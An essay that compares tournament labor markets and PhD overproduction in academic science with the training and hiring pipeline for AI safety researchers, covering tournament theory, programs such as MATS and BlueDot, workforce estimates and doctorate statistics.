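# Tournament labor markets and PhD overproduction in academic science as a precedent for AI safety

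## How scientists and AI safety researchers are trained and hired

Universities in the United States and most other rich countries award far more science doctorates than they have professorships to fill. Economists and sociologists have studied this imbalance for decades, partly because it persists when it might be expected to correct itself. Some of them explain it by describing academic science as a tournament, a competition in which pay or position depends on rank among rivals rather than absolute output. Tournaments can keep attracting entrants even when most of them lose, and the senior scientists who run laboratories have their own reasons to keep admitting more.

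AI safety is a much younger and smaller field than academic science. Its technical researchers look for ways to stop advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and its non-technical staff work on policy, regulation and advocacy to the same end. Many students, engineers and scientists now want to join, and the best-known training programs turn most applicants away. That makes academia a natural precedent. If doctoral training led many capable people into years of temporary work with no permanent post at the end, the same could happen to people now trying to become AI safety researchers. How good the precedent is depends on who pays beginners, who decides whether they advance, and how long that takes.

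### The academic ladder

Much of the research on scientific careers concerns the American system, and other countries differ in the details. A scientific career starts with the PhD, which takes five or six years in most American science departments and three or four in Britain. A committee of professors decides whom the department admits. In laboratory subjects, a student also needs a principal investigator who is willing to take them on. This is the professor who heads a laboratory, raises its money and chooses its staff.

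Science PhD students usually pay no tuition and receive a modest stipend. The stipend may come from the principal investigator's research grant, from the university in return for teaching, or from a fellowship the student won. Much of the grant money is public. In the United States, it comes largely from agencies such as the National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation. At the end of the PhD, a small committee that includes the supervisor judges the dissertation.

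Most people who still want to be professors then take a postdoc, a temporary research job under a senior scientist. Hiring is informal. A principal investigator with grant money picks someone, often after an email, an interview and a call to the candidate's old supervisor, and seldom needs a committee's approval. The contract lasts a year or a few years, and renewal depends on the grant. A minority of postdocs win fellowships of their own, which gives them more choice of laboratory. Many people do a second postdoc.

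The tenure-track post, usually with the title of assistant professor, is the first job that can become permanent. A group, rather than one scientist, decides who gets it. Once the university approves the position, a search committee reads the applications, which can number several hundred, and invites a few candidates to give a talk and meet the faculty. The department then votes, and a dean approves the choice. The university pays all or much of the salary and provides start-up money for equipment and the first staff, though medical schools often expect faculty to raise much of their salary from grants. New professors then have to win grants, which panels of other scientists judge, and they use part of the money to employ and train PhD students and postdocs.

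The tenure review comes about six years later. The department collects letters from senior scholars at other universities and votes, and then a wider committee and the university's leadership confirm or overturn the result. Professors with tenure can lose their jobs only for serious misconduct or neglect, or in a situation like a financial emergency. A professor who doesn't get tenure normally has to leave after one more year.

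Someone who starts a PhD at 22, finishes in six years and spends four more as a postdoc is 32 by the time a search committee decides whether to hire them, and 38 by the tenure decision. Only a minority of science PhDs ever reach that stage. The person who decides on a trainee's next contract is often the same person whose grant pays for it and whose laboratory benefits from the work.

### The route into AI safety

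People usually enter AI safety research by taking a course, then a fellowship, then a job or grant, though nobody designed this route or has to follow it. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* contrasts the field with medicine, saying that AI safety has no set path that newcomers can follow and expect a job at the end. It says people find jobs through other people more than through job boards, and advises allowing about a year for study and job hunting.

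BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with a staff of seven, teaches the basic arguments and research areas of AI safety in intensive online courses that last less than a week. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. No one knows how many of them would have got there without BlueDot, though 80,000 Hours uses 10% as an illustrative figure. For people who need engineering skills, a program called ARENA runs a one-month bootcamp on how to build and study the kind of neural network behind current chatbots. It also puts the material online for people who prefer to work alone.

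The next step is the AI safety fellowship, a months-long program in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Some fellowships are part-time, remote and unpaid, so people can do them alongside a job or degree, and applicants often use them to get a first publication. The more selective ones are full-time and paid, with an office. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what people in the field have written about hiring, describes fellowships as the default way for researchers to enter the field and projects that at least 2,000 people will finish one this year.

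The best documented of them is MATS, a nonprofit program that pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), transparency or security. The program has grown quickly, and MATS (2026) announced in its call for autumn applications that it would move to three cohorts a year.

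MATS reported the 75% figure itself. The program is also prestigious, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that MATS may place its fellows better than most other programs do.

MATS and its mentors both take part in selecting fellows. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS screened all applicants centrally with written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and gave applicants for experimental work further tests, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then interviewed applicants and ranked those they wanted to work with, and a matching process combined their rankings with the applicants' own. Mentors therefore have about as much say over whom they take on as principal investigators do, but they can get twelve weeks of a fellow's work without raising a grant. Fellows in that cohort get a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing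 and food, and MATS relies on donations to run its programs.

Company programs again combine funding and mentorship. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has funded and mentored more than 200 fellows since early 2025. They work on questions that the company ranks among its highest priorities.

A MATS fellow who does well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of applicants for this extension, which is the field's closest equivalent to a postdoc, though shorter. After the extension, or instead of it, fellows take jobs at AI companies, nonprofits, universities or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some instead do independent research on temporary personal grants, and a few start organizations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behavior, grew out of a MATS cohort.

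The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than anything on paper. Companies and governments pay their own staff, while nonprofits and grant holders depend mostly on philanthropy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. A safety researcher outside the companies may have only one or two serious places to apply for funding, whereas a professor whose proposal fails at one agency can often try another.

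The academic and AI safety career ladders also overlap. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* mainly distinguishes contributors, who carry out experiments or proofs, from research leads, who propose projects and run teams. A strong software engineer can apply for contributor jobs straight away, without a doctorate. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, and entry to a top-20 machine learning program now seems to require published work, something like a first-author workshop paper plus a minor part in a major conference paper. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues, from personal impression, that newcomers who want to lead research undervalue the degree, and that independent research or engineering jobs usually prepare them much worse. Newcomers who follow this advice compete in academia and AI safety at the same time.

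AI safety has no equivalent of the tenure review, in which a committee decides in the sixth year whether to keep someone permanently. Its jobs are ordinary employment, which an employer can end. The route into the field is also far shorter. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Less talented or less lucky people take longer, and the comparison with academia depends a good deal on how much longer.

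### How many people work in the field

No official body counts AI safety workers. The most detailed estimate, made by Stephen McAleese in September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400. For the new count, McAleese listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations and used their websites, staff lists and publications to make an informed guess at how many people in each worked on safety.

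Some of those guesses are too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is counted as 25, although perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. More of the guesses seem too low. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is counted as 10, but one of its own researchers put the technical staff at 18. Most importantly, the method misses people who do safety research in places that don't call themselves AI safety organizations, including many university groups and Chinese institutes. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, a broader category.

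The training programs' own numbers also suggest an undercount. If the 75% holds for all 631 MATS participants, that makes about 470 people, and BlueDot's nearly 1,000 would almost fill the field. The two groups overlap, some of these people found their jobs after September 2025, and both programs may well define safety roles broadly. Even so, a total of 1,100 seems too low to include them and everyone who entered the field another way.

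McAleese's count also covers only people at organizations, plus a few named individuals. It lists MATS with 20 FTEs, which must be its staff, since its fellows are far more numerous. The count therefore leaves out fellows, most independent researchers on grants, and everyone still applying. This gap matters more for the comparison with academia than the previous one, because the count roughly measures how many posts exist, and there is no good estimate of how many people are seeking them.

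### The argument from precedent

The claim that AI safety is repeating academia's history sounds like a single claim, but it rests on six premises:

1. Rewards are few and go by rank. A small number of posts carry most of the security and freedom, and a candidate wins one by ranking above the others, however good the others are.
2. The field trains more people than it has posts for, year after year.
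3. Those who do the training gain from it, because trainees are cheap labor. They would lose something if they trained fewer.
4. Entrants accept poor odds or misjudge them. Some know the odds and go ahead anyway, while others think the odds don't apply to them.
5. Early luck and noisy selection decide much of who wins, so the people who get the posts are not reliably the best of those who tried.
6. Those who lose wait in temporary posts, and leaving is costly, whether in income, in skills that other employers don't want, or in the feeling of having failed.

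Few posts and many trainees are enough to make a competition crowded, but crowding alone is no scandal, since acting and professional sport are crowded too. The premises about cheap labor and misjudged odds are meant to explain why the crowding persists, when one would expect bad odds to put people off and employers to tire of training staff they cannot keep. Noisy selection makes a rejection less informative, since a person turned down by three programs has learned little if the programs would have disagreed with one another anyway. Most of the harm to individuals depends on the last premise. If the losers could leave after a year with useful skills and a good job waiting, the arrangement might be a fair gamble, perhaps even an efficient way for a young field to find out who is good at the work.

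Academia could well satisfy all six premises while AI safety satisfies only some. Each premise therefore needs to be tested separately, first on academic science, where researchers have had decades to gather data, and then on AI safety, where much of the evidence comes from the programs themselves.

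## What a tournament labor market is

The premise that academic rewards are few and go by rank comes from a labor economics paper about companies, Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain why a company might triple a vice-president's salary on the day it makes them president, when their skills can't have tripled overnight. They argued that the salary is a prize that gives every junior manager who might one day win it a reason to work hard. The company can therefore get its money back over many careers, even if the president's own work isn't worth the salary.

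A tenured professorship could work the same way. Its security and freedom might be a generous reward for what a professor does in any one year, but still be worth offering if the hope of winning them kept a whole cohort of young scientists working hard.

### Two workers, two prizes

Lazear and Rosen treat a career as a single contest between two workers of equal ability. Each decides how much effort to make, by which they mean mainly the effort of acquiring skills early in life, and luck does the rest:

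output = e + ε

Here e is effort and ε is luck, which each worker draws independently from the same distribution with mean zero. The employer sees output but cannot tell how much of it came from effort. Whoever produces more gets the prize W₁ and the other gets the smaller prize W₂, whatever the margin. Each additional unit of effort adds more to the worker's cost, C(e), than the one before.

If worker j wins with probability P, their expected payoff is

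P·W₁ + (1 − P)·W₂ − C(eⱼ)

Worker j beats worker k whenever j's lead in effort is bigger than k's lead in luck. Let g be the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. A little more effort then raises P at the rate g(eⱼ − eₖ), and turning a loss into a win is worth W₁ − W₂. So j keeps adding effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

(W₁ − W₂) · g(eⱼ − eₖ) = C′(eⱼ)

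Because the workers are identical, they end up making the same effort, and the lead in effort is zero:

(W₁ − W₂) · g(0) = C′(e)

In equilibrium, therefore, the marginal cost of effort equals the prize spread multiplied by g(0), the density of the luck difference at zero. This density measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be almost equal.

Suppose the prizes are 12 and 2, a spread of 10, and the cost of effort is C(e) = e²/2, so C′(e) = e. Each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The difference between two workers' luck has standard deviation σ√2, and its density at zero is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. Each worker's effort is about 10 × 0.28/σ, which is 2.8 when σ = 1 and 1.4 when σ = 2.

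Noise weakens the incentive because extra effort changes the result only when the two workers would otherwise have nearly tied. With σ = 1, another 0.1 of effort raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. With σ = 2, near ties are half as common and the same effort raises it by only 1.4 points. To restore the old level of effort, an employer would have to double the spread to 20.

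Adding 100 to both prizes wouldn't change anyone's effort, because the spread would still be 10. In the model, the level of the prizes affects only whether people enter. The expected prize in the example is 7. Effort costs each worker about 4 when σ = 1 and about 1 when σ = 2, so the contest is worth about 3 to a worker in the less noisy case and about 6 in the noisier one. Someone whose outside option (the best job they could take instead of competing) is worth 5 would enter only the noisier contest. When prizes are fixed and workers are equally able, more luck reduces effort and makes entering more attractive.

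The model also breaks down if there is too little luck. With σ = 0.5, the condition gives an effort of 5.6, which costs about 16. Either worker would do better to make no effort, because an even chance of an extra 10 is worth less than that. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests like this are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

An employer may pay by rank because it is often easier to tell who did better than to measure how much each person produced. Ranking also cancels out any luck that the contestants share, such as a bad year for the whole company. But Lazear and Rosen show that a fixed standard, with higher pay for anyone who beats it, can produce the same effort. If there is no shared luck, a fixed standard is also less noisy, because each person's result depends only on their own luck and not on a rival's. An employer who takes everyone above a certain standard isn't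 running a tournament, however hard the standard is to meet. This distinction matters for whether AI safety jobs are rank prizes.

Another reason university departments rank people is that they usually have only one post to fill. Even if a search committee could measure every applicant perfectly and found ten who deserved a professorship, it would have to turn nine away.

### Markets that look like tournaments

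People often describe academia as a superstar market, a winner-take-all market, a lottery or a drug gang. These comparisons overlap with the tournament model but point to different sources of unfairness or waste.

Sherwin Rosen described superstar markets in a separate article, also in 1981. A recording lets one singer reach millions of listeners for little more than the cost of reaching thousands, and most listeners would rather hear the best singer than two who are nearly as good. Small differences in talent then produce huge differences in income. A star who pulls further ahead sells more and earns more, whereas the winner of Lazear and Rosen's contest gets a prize fixed in advance, W₁, whatever the margin. Scientific readership somewhat resembles a superstar market, since everyone can read the best paper on a subject, but the hiring of assistant professors doesn't, because even the best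 candidate can fill only one post.

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook popularized the term "winner-take-all market" for a market in which small differences in performance bring very large differences in reward. These include superstar markets and many tournaments. *Winner-Take-All Markets* (Frank and Cook, 2013) builds on Rosen's work to argue that the distribution of opportunities has changed in recent decades, while the distribution of talent has not. Frank's earlier essay for The American Prospect gives two causes: technology that lets the best performers serve wider markets, and more open bidding for them. It lists academia among the fields affected.

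Frank is mainly interested in how many people enter. Each newcomer reduces everyone else's chances but has no reason to take that into account, much as a driver ignores the pollution that other people breathe.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each entrant's talent is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, only the best entrant produces anything, and that person keeps the full value of their talent. Everyone could earn 5 in another job. With n entrants, the best will be worth 100n/(n + 1) on average, so each entrant can expect 100/(n + 1), and people will keep entering until there are 19 of them. But four entrants would be best for society, because the fourth raises the winner's expected value from 75 to 80, just matching the 5 they could earn elsewhere, and the fifth adds only 3.3. The other 15 enter even though everyone has judged the odds correctly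 and chosen reasonably.

The example exaggerates the waste in science, where the losers also produce something. A postdoc who never becomes a professor may have published ten useful papers. Frank describes a second kind of waste, in which contestants invest in improvements that cancel out, as athletes do when they all take steroids. An extra postdoc position might be partly like that. If every candidate takes one, nobody moves up the ranking, but the candidates still produce research.

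A tournament differs from a lottery in that effort improves a contestant's odds of winning. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Lotteries vs. Tournaments* points out that professors tend to call academic hiring a tournament, which flatters them, while people who failed to get posts call it a lottery. The post rejects the lottery view because candidates who publish more tend to get the better jobs and a search can take a committee 100 hours. Those points are right, but the post also says that tournament winners don't win at random, and in Lazear and Rosen's basic model they do, in a sense. Both workers make the same effort, so the luckier one produces more and wins without being any better. The contest is still a tournament because either worker would have had worse odds with less effort. A rejected applicant can therefore be right that luck decided the result, but it doesn't follow that the work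 made no difference.

In *How academia resembles a drug gang* (2013), the political scientist Alexandre Afonso starts from a study of a Chicago gang whose street sellers made about $3.30 an hour, less than they could have earned at McDonald's, and stayed for the small chance of becoming a boss. Academia also has outsiders who accept low pay and insecurity in the hope of becoming insiders. Afonso writes mainly about what economists call an insider-outsider labor market, where some people have secure jobs and others do much of the work on temporary contracts. Senior academics can pass their teaching to people on casual contracts and spend the time on research.

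This is a claim about contracts, and it can be true without a tournament. If outsiders simply waited their turn for permanent jobs, they would be strictly divided from insiders but would not be competing. Conversely, a company that gives a bonus to the best of its ten permanent salespeople is running a tournament without outsiders. Afonso also finds that the line between insiders and outsiders differs by country. Germany had decent conditions for PhD students and full professors but years of temporary jobs in between, while Britain offered permanent lectureships earlier and relied on PhD students and hourly paid staff for much of its teaching. The top jobs could be similarly rewarding in both countries even though conditions for those waiting to get them were very different.

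The economist Chris Blattman replied, in a post also called *How academia resembles a drug gang*, that students and science seem to benefit at the expense of PhD students, and he called this a well-functioning market. It may work well for people who use the research, but the gang comparison doesn't settle whether researchers are taking a fair gamble.

### Do scientists respond like contestants?

Economists applied Lazear and Rosen's model to American bioscience in 2001, using survey data from the National Science Foundation and interviews with principal investigators. They argued that biology suits a tournament because many laboratories have similar talent and equipment. When a new technique appears, any of them could make the next discovery, and the one that finishes the key experiment a week before its rivals can get most of the credit.

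The survey data are consistent with this account. Nearly a third of PhD biologists worked 60 hours a week or more, compared with 24% of other PhD scientists, and biologists published about 40% more papers than scientists in other fields. Among biologists, working five more hours a week was associated with one more publication, and each publication with about 0.9% more salary. Women without children worked longer hours than men without children, but mothers worked far fewer hours than fathers. The economists thought mothers' shorter hours were especially damaging in biology, where papers go out of date faster than in any other science and a break is hard to make up.

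None of this proves that a prize caused the long hours. Cell cultures and laboratory animals need attention at weekends, and people who love the work may both work more and publish more. The salary figure also fits the model poorly, since a steady 0.9% for each paper looks more like piecework than a prize. For the model to apply, the prize has to be the independent post or scientific fame, and the survey figures on hours and salaries don't measure the value of either.

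The account also conflates two contests, one among principal investigators for discoveries and one among their trainees for posts. One investigator told the economists that three postdocs working all the time gave a better chance of publishing first than two postdocs and free weekends. This incentive for senior scientists to hire helps explain laboratories' demand for cheap labor, but it doesn't show how postdocs respond to their odds of getting a post.

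Italian universities come closer to a test of that. Checchi, De Fraja and Verzillo (2020), in *Incentives and Careers in Academia*, studied academics there between 1990 and 2011. The state fixed salaries by rank and seniority, and nobody could get a raise by threatening to leave, so promotion was almost the only incentive. Each academic competed only within one of 371 narrow fields, with a new round of posts about every four years, so people could form a good idea of how many rivals and posts there would be. Checchi and colleagues matched staff records to more than a million journal articles and compared each academic's output when competition was tighter with the same person's output when it was looser.

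Their model drops the assumption that everyone is equally able. In Lazear and Rosen's example with σ = 1, if one worker were 2 units ahead, the density of the luck difference at that point would be 0.10 instead of 0.28, so extra effort would be worth about a third as much to either worker. With many candidates for several posts, the value of extra effort depends on how close a candidate is to the line between the last person promoted and the first person rejected. Someone far below the line gains little by working harder, as does someone far above it, who is safe anyway. Tougher competition moves the line up, which brings some strong researchers closer to it and leaves weaker ones further behind.

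The results mostly agreed with this. When there were fewer posts or more rivals, the more productive academics published more and the less productive ones published less. The exception was assistant professors in the bottom half of their field, whose output rose slightly. Academics also responded to how closely past promotions in their field had followed publication records. When that link was one standard deviation tighter, the output of assistant professors in the top tenth of their field was higher by 9% of the average full professor's output, while that of assistant professors in the bottom half was lower by 2.5% of that average.

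Fields with strong competition could also differ in other ways, so Checchi and colleagues used a 1999 rule that limited candidates to five applications a year. The government wanted to reduce the work of selection panels, and few academics could have anticipated the rule. The limit reduced the number of candidates per post in fields with many new posts but made no difference in fields with only a handful. Output rose in both groups after the reform, but it rose less among academics whom the limit affected, as one would expect if weaker competition had reduced the pressure on them.

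The finding about competition is still the less secure of the two. When Checchi and colleagues corrected for the possibility that people choose fields that suit their strengths, some of the estimates for posts and rivals changed sign, while the estimates for publication records held up. They also had to use published papers as a proxy for effort. The contestants had little to lose, because Italian academics got tenure after a short probation, and an assistant professor who missed promotion stayed an assistant professor. The study is good evidence that a prize affects how hard academics work once they have a secure job, but it offers little evidence about who would enter a contest in which the losers have to leave.

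### One big prize or several smaller ones

Giving the whole prize to the winner doesn't necessarily get the most work out of contestants. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) asked how an organization should divide a fixed prize budget among equally able contestants to get the most effort. They found that the best division depends on the kind of luck involved.

Normally distributed luck rarely strays far from the average, so the best few contestants finish close together. A little more effort can then easily move someone from second to first, and giving all the prize money to first place draws the most effort from everyone. With heavy-tailed luck, extreme values are fairly common, and the luckiest contestant may finish so far ahead that nobody could have caught up by working harder. The close finishes are further down the ranking, so prizes have to differ between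 those places to encourage effort.

The best way to divide the prize money depends on the failure rate of the luck distribution, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f is the density and F(x) is the probability of a value no higher than x. This rate measures how likely a value is to be right at x, given that it is at least x. If the rate rises with x, as it does for normal luck, winner-take-all is best. If it falls, the best scheme gives everyone except the last contestant an equal prize. If it rises and then falls, the best number of prizes can be anywhere from one to one fewer than the number of contestants, and it grows with the number of contestants. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's heavy-tailed examples, with ten contestants, sharing the money among the top nine makes the return to extra effort five times as large as a single prize would.

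Luck in research could easily be heavy-tailed, since a few chance findings make whole careers. Drugov and Ryvkin include researchers among people whose ideas arrive at random, but they don't measure how uneven that luck is. If it is very uneven, a university system might get more work out of young scientists by offering many modest permanent posts instead of a few lavish ones, and the contest would also be less cruel.

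But scientists can choose how much risk to take, and this changes the result. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models contestants who choose both their effort and their level of risk, as a biologist does when deciding between a safe extension of last year's paper and a long shot. Winner-take-all prizes then produce the most effort again, for a wide range of effort costs. Contestants who can gamble can aim for a spectacular result without the steeply rising effort cost of producing one reliably, and a large top prize makes that worth attempting.

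The extra effort may not justify the extra risk-taking, however. Kim and colleagues note that an organization that dislikes erratic results has a reason to share the prizes. They also describe earlier research on contests in which people differ in ability and choose only how much risk to take. In those contests, making promotion less competitive reduced risk-taking and improved selection, because weaker candidates' risks no longer made it hard to tell who was good. For science, the best division of prizes seems to depend on whether funders most want hard work, occasional breakthroughs or an accurate choice of professors.

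### Effort, entry and who set the prize

The tournament model explains effort fairly well. The Italian evidence mostly fits it, and the American biologists' long hours are at least consistent with it. The model explains much less about entry, which is the main subject of the argument about surplus PhDs.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, people enter a contest only if the expected prize, minus the cost of effort, is at least as good as their outside option. If posts became scarcer and nothing else changed, the contest would be worth less and some people would stop entering. A large prize can therefore explain why people accept long odds, but not why they would keep entering once the odds were too long for the prize to justify. Frank's argument explains why there can be too many entrants even if they all calculate correctly, but there too people stop entering once the average entrant would do better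 elsewhere. People might keep entering anyway because they enjoy research enough to accept less for it, overrate their chances, or like gambling on a small chance of a very large reward. Wealth may also contribute, since richer workers in Lazear and Rosen's numerical examples were more willing to accept a contest instead of piecework.

In the model, a company also designs the contest. It pays the prizes and owns what the contestants produce, so it has a reason to get the spread between prizes right. If the spread is too big, people work too hard, and a rival company can attract them with a smaller one. Lazear and Rosen show that this competition between employers leads to an efficient result, in which the value of the last unit of effort equals the burden it puts on the worker.

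Nobody has that role in academic science. The number of professorships universities create depends on student numbers, budgets and retirements. Public agencies pay for many of the trainees, and principal investigators benefit from the trainees' work without having to provide the permanent posts they hope for. Even in Italy, where the government authorized every senior post, it changed the competition unintentionally in 1999 while trying to reduce the amount committees had to read. So an academic career's resemblance to a tournament is no reason to think that its prizes are the right size, or that the number of contestants suits anyone except their employers.

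## Counting surplus doctorates

The claim that science produces too many PhDs can mean that there are more PhDs than faculty posts, more than there are jobs that use the training, or more than society gains from. A chemist who designs batteries for a car company has no faculty post but uses the training. A chemist who sells insurance doesn't use it, but may have done enough good research as a student to justify what the public paid for the training.

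The best-known statistics compare the number of PhDs with the number of faculty posts. They are direct evidence on whether academic science trains more people than it has posts for, but they can't show whether the extra training was wasted.

### Eight PhDs for every professor

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed a measure from epidemiology. The basic reproduction number of a disease, R0, is the average number of people whom each patient infects, and a disease with an R0 above one spreads. The academic reproduction number is the average number of new PhDs a professor graduates over a whole career:

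R0 = (PhDs awarded per year ÷ number of professors) × length of a career in years

The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?*, goes through the example of MIT, which had 1,000 professors and awarded about 500 PhDs a year. On average, each professor therefore graduated one PhD every two years, or 10 over a 20-year career. This career total is called R0, and for American engineering it was 7.8. If the number of posts never changes, each professor leaves one vacancy for those 7.8 graduates, so only about 12.8% can become professors. Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2014) applied the same measure to American biomedical science and found one tenure-track post for every 6.3 graduates, enough for about 16% of them.

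The figures for narrow specialties are less reliable. Larson and colleagues' estimates ranged from 1 in mining engineering to 19 in environmental engineering. Roy, Velasco and Edwards repeated the calculation with data for 2006 to 2021 in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (2024), and environmental engineering again had the highest R0, at 17.3. But universities can report their environmental engineers jointly with civil engineers, and when Roy and colleagues combined the related categories, R0 was only 6.3.

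### How growth changes the odds

The 12.8% figure also assumes that universities create no new posts. In the model that Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, used, a post opens either because a professor leaves or because a university expands. Professors leave when they retire, fail to get tenure or take a job elsewhere. If N is the number of posts, g is their yearly growth rate and e is the share of professors who leave each year, then

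yearly openings = N × (g + e)

Dividing the openings by the number of new PhDs gives the share of graduates who can get a post. An R0 of 7.8 over 20 years means that 1,000 engineering professors graduate 390 PhDs a year, while 50 of the professors leave. Growth then makes a large difference:

| Yearly change in number of posts | Openings per year | Share of new PhDs who can get one |
|---|---|---|
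| −1% | 40 | 10% |
| 0 | 50 | 13% |
| +2% | 70 | 18% |
| +5% | 100 | 26% |

To place every graduate, universities would have to expand their engineering faculties by 34% a year. Even 5% growth would be hard to sustain, because it would double the number of professors in about 14 years, and they would then graduate twice as many PhDs. If growth then stopped, a graduate's odds of getting a faculty post would immediately fall from 26% back to 13%, and students who had entered when posts were more plentiful would graduate into the worse market.

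The number of openings also depends on how quickly professors leave. In 1994, American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70, and Roy and colleagues note that professors have since retired much later. If the average career lengthened from 20 years to 25, only 40 of the 1,000 professors would leave each year instead of 50, which would cut openings by a fifth.

Hiring in AI safety depends far more on growth than hiring in academia does. McAleese estimates that the field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Another year at that rate would add 440 jobs to the 1,100 that existed in 2025, and departures would open more. If growth stopped and a tenth of the staff left each year (an assumed rate), there would be 110 openings a year, while at least 2,000 people are likely to finish a fellowship this year. The odds of finding a job could therefore worsen quickly if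 funders merely stopped expanding, though these figures can't be used to calculate anyone's actual odds because the count is incomplete and some fellows do more than one program or already have a job.

### Calculated odds and real careers

Roy and colleagues estimated that engineering PhDs had an average 12.4% chance of getting a tenure-track post between 2006 and 2021. The chance fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then stayed between 11.3% and 12% through 2021. They left out 2019 because the reported faculty numbers were implausibly high.

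Roy and colleagues calculated these odds by dividing one by R0 for each year, not from hiring records. They assumed a 20-year career and a constant number of posts throughout, so the whole decline comes from a rise in PhDs per professor per year, from about 0.27 to 0.46. If engineering faculties were growing in 2006, the real odds were better than 18.5%.

Data on actual careers show a similar pattern, though the numbers vary with when researchers look. *Shaping the Future of Research*, a paper by junior scientists, reports that the share of life science PhDs in a tenure-track post five years after graduating fell from 17.3% in 1993 to 10.6% in 2010. Many biomedical PhDs are still postdocs after five years, so some of the others will have become professors later. According to *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development*, about one in three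 biomedical doctoral students could expect to join the tenure track three decades ago, whereas fewer than a quarter of PhD scientists now hold tenured or tenure-track posts. If that share includes older scientists hired when posts were easier to get, it overstates the odds for new graduates.

*The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* (Reithmeier, O'Leary et al., 2019) provides a more direct count, based on internet searches for all 10,886 people who earned a PhD at the university from 2000 to 2015. In 2016, 26% were tenure-track professors, and 51% worked somewhere in post-secondary education. The study covers every discipline at one leading university, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with the American engineering figure, and Canadian PhDs in general may do worse. The number of PhDs Toronto awarded each year nearly doubled over the period, with the largest increases in the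 physical and life sciences.

A candidate's chance of getting a post in any one year can be much lower than the chance of ever getting one. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of a field in which, each year, 500 new PhDs want faculty posts and only 100 posts open. If nobody gives up, 2,000 people are still looking after five years. One in five graduates has found a post by then, but fewer than one in 20 candidates succeeded in the fifth year's search, because 2,100 were competing for 100 posts. A crowded job search can therefore reflect candidates left over from earlier years as well as the size of the latest class.

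### PhDs who didn't want to be professors

Neuroskeptic objects that Larson and colleagues' approach treats every graduate as a would-be professor. Many PhDs choose other work, so the right R0 must be above one, perhaps far above it. Larson and colleagues acknowledged that some graduates opt out but didn't estimate how many. Without that number, nobody can tell how large the surplus of disappointed candidates is.

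Roy and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey of 3,253 graduate students in which fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If half of engineering PhDs wanted faculty posts, an R0 of 2 would provide a post for each of them. The actual average was 8.1, so roughly one in four of those who wanted a post would get one. There would be enough posts only if about one graduate in eight wanted one.

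Postdocs are another useful group, since many of them hope to become professors. Roy and colleagues cite research in which about 33% of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering found a tenure-track post within five or six years of the PhD. That's much higher than 12.4%, but about two-thirds still hadn't found one.

Students' career preferences also depend on which jobs they think they can get. *A cross-institutional analysis* gives a growing preference for other careers as one reason fewer biomedical PhDs become professors. But a student who wanted to be a professor and then watched older colleagues fail to find posts may well prefer industry by the time they are surveyed. Roy and colleagues themselves describe the change in aspirations as corresponding to the shortage of posts. The objection shows that an R0 of eight doesn't mean seven failed academics, but some graduates who say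 they don't want a faculty post may have given up on getting one.

The size of the PhD surplus depends on which jobs count. Pielke (2025), in *So You Want to Go Pro?*, compares PhDs with college basketball players. NBA teams drafted only 3.8% of the players in the top college division who were eligible for the 2023 draft, but an estimated 48% played professionally somewhere the next year. Counting only NBA jobs suggests that colleges train far too many players, but that conclusion is less certain when the count includes every professional league.

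### Jobs that use the training

The main American evidence on other jobs comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates* covers everyone who earns a research doctorate (not a medical or law degree) from an American university. Graduates report their plans as they finish their degrees, and 91.5% of the 2024 graduates completed the survey.

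US universities awarded 58,131 doctorates in the year to June 2024, up from 57,806 the year before, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Science and engineering accounted for 45,929 of them, 65% more than 20 years earlier. Among the science and engineering graduates who said whether they had a definite job or postdoc to go to, 70% did, the same share as in 2004. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which PhDs are increasingly unable to find work.

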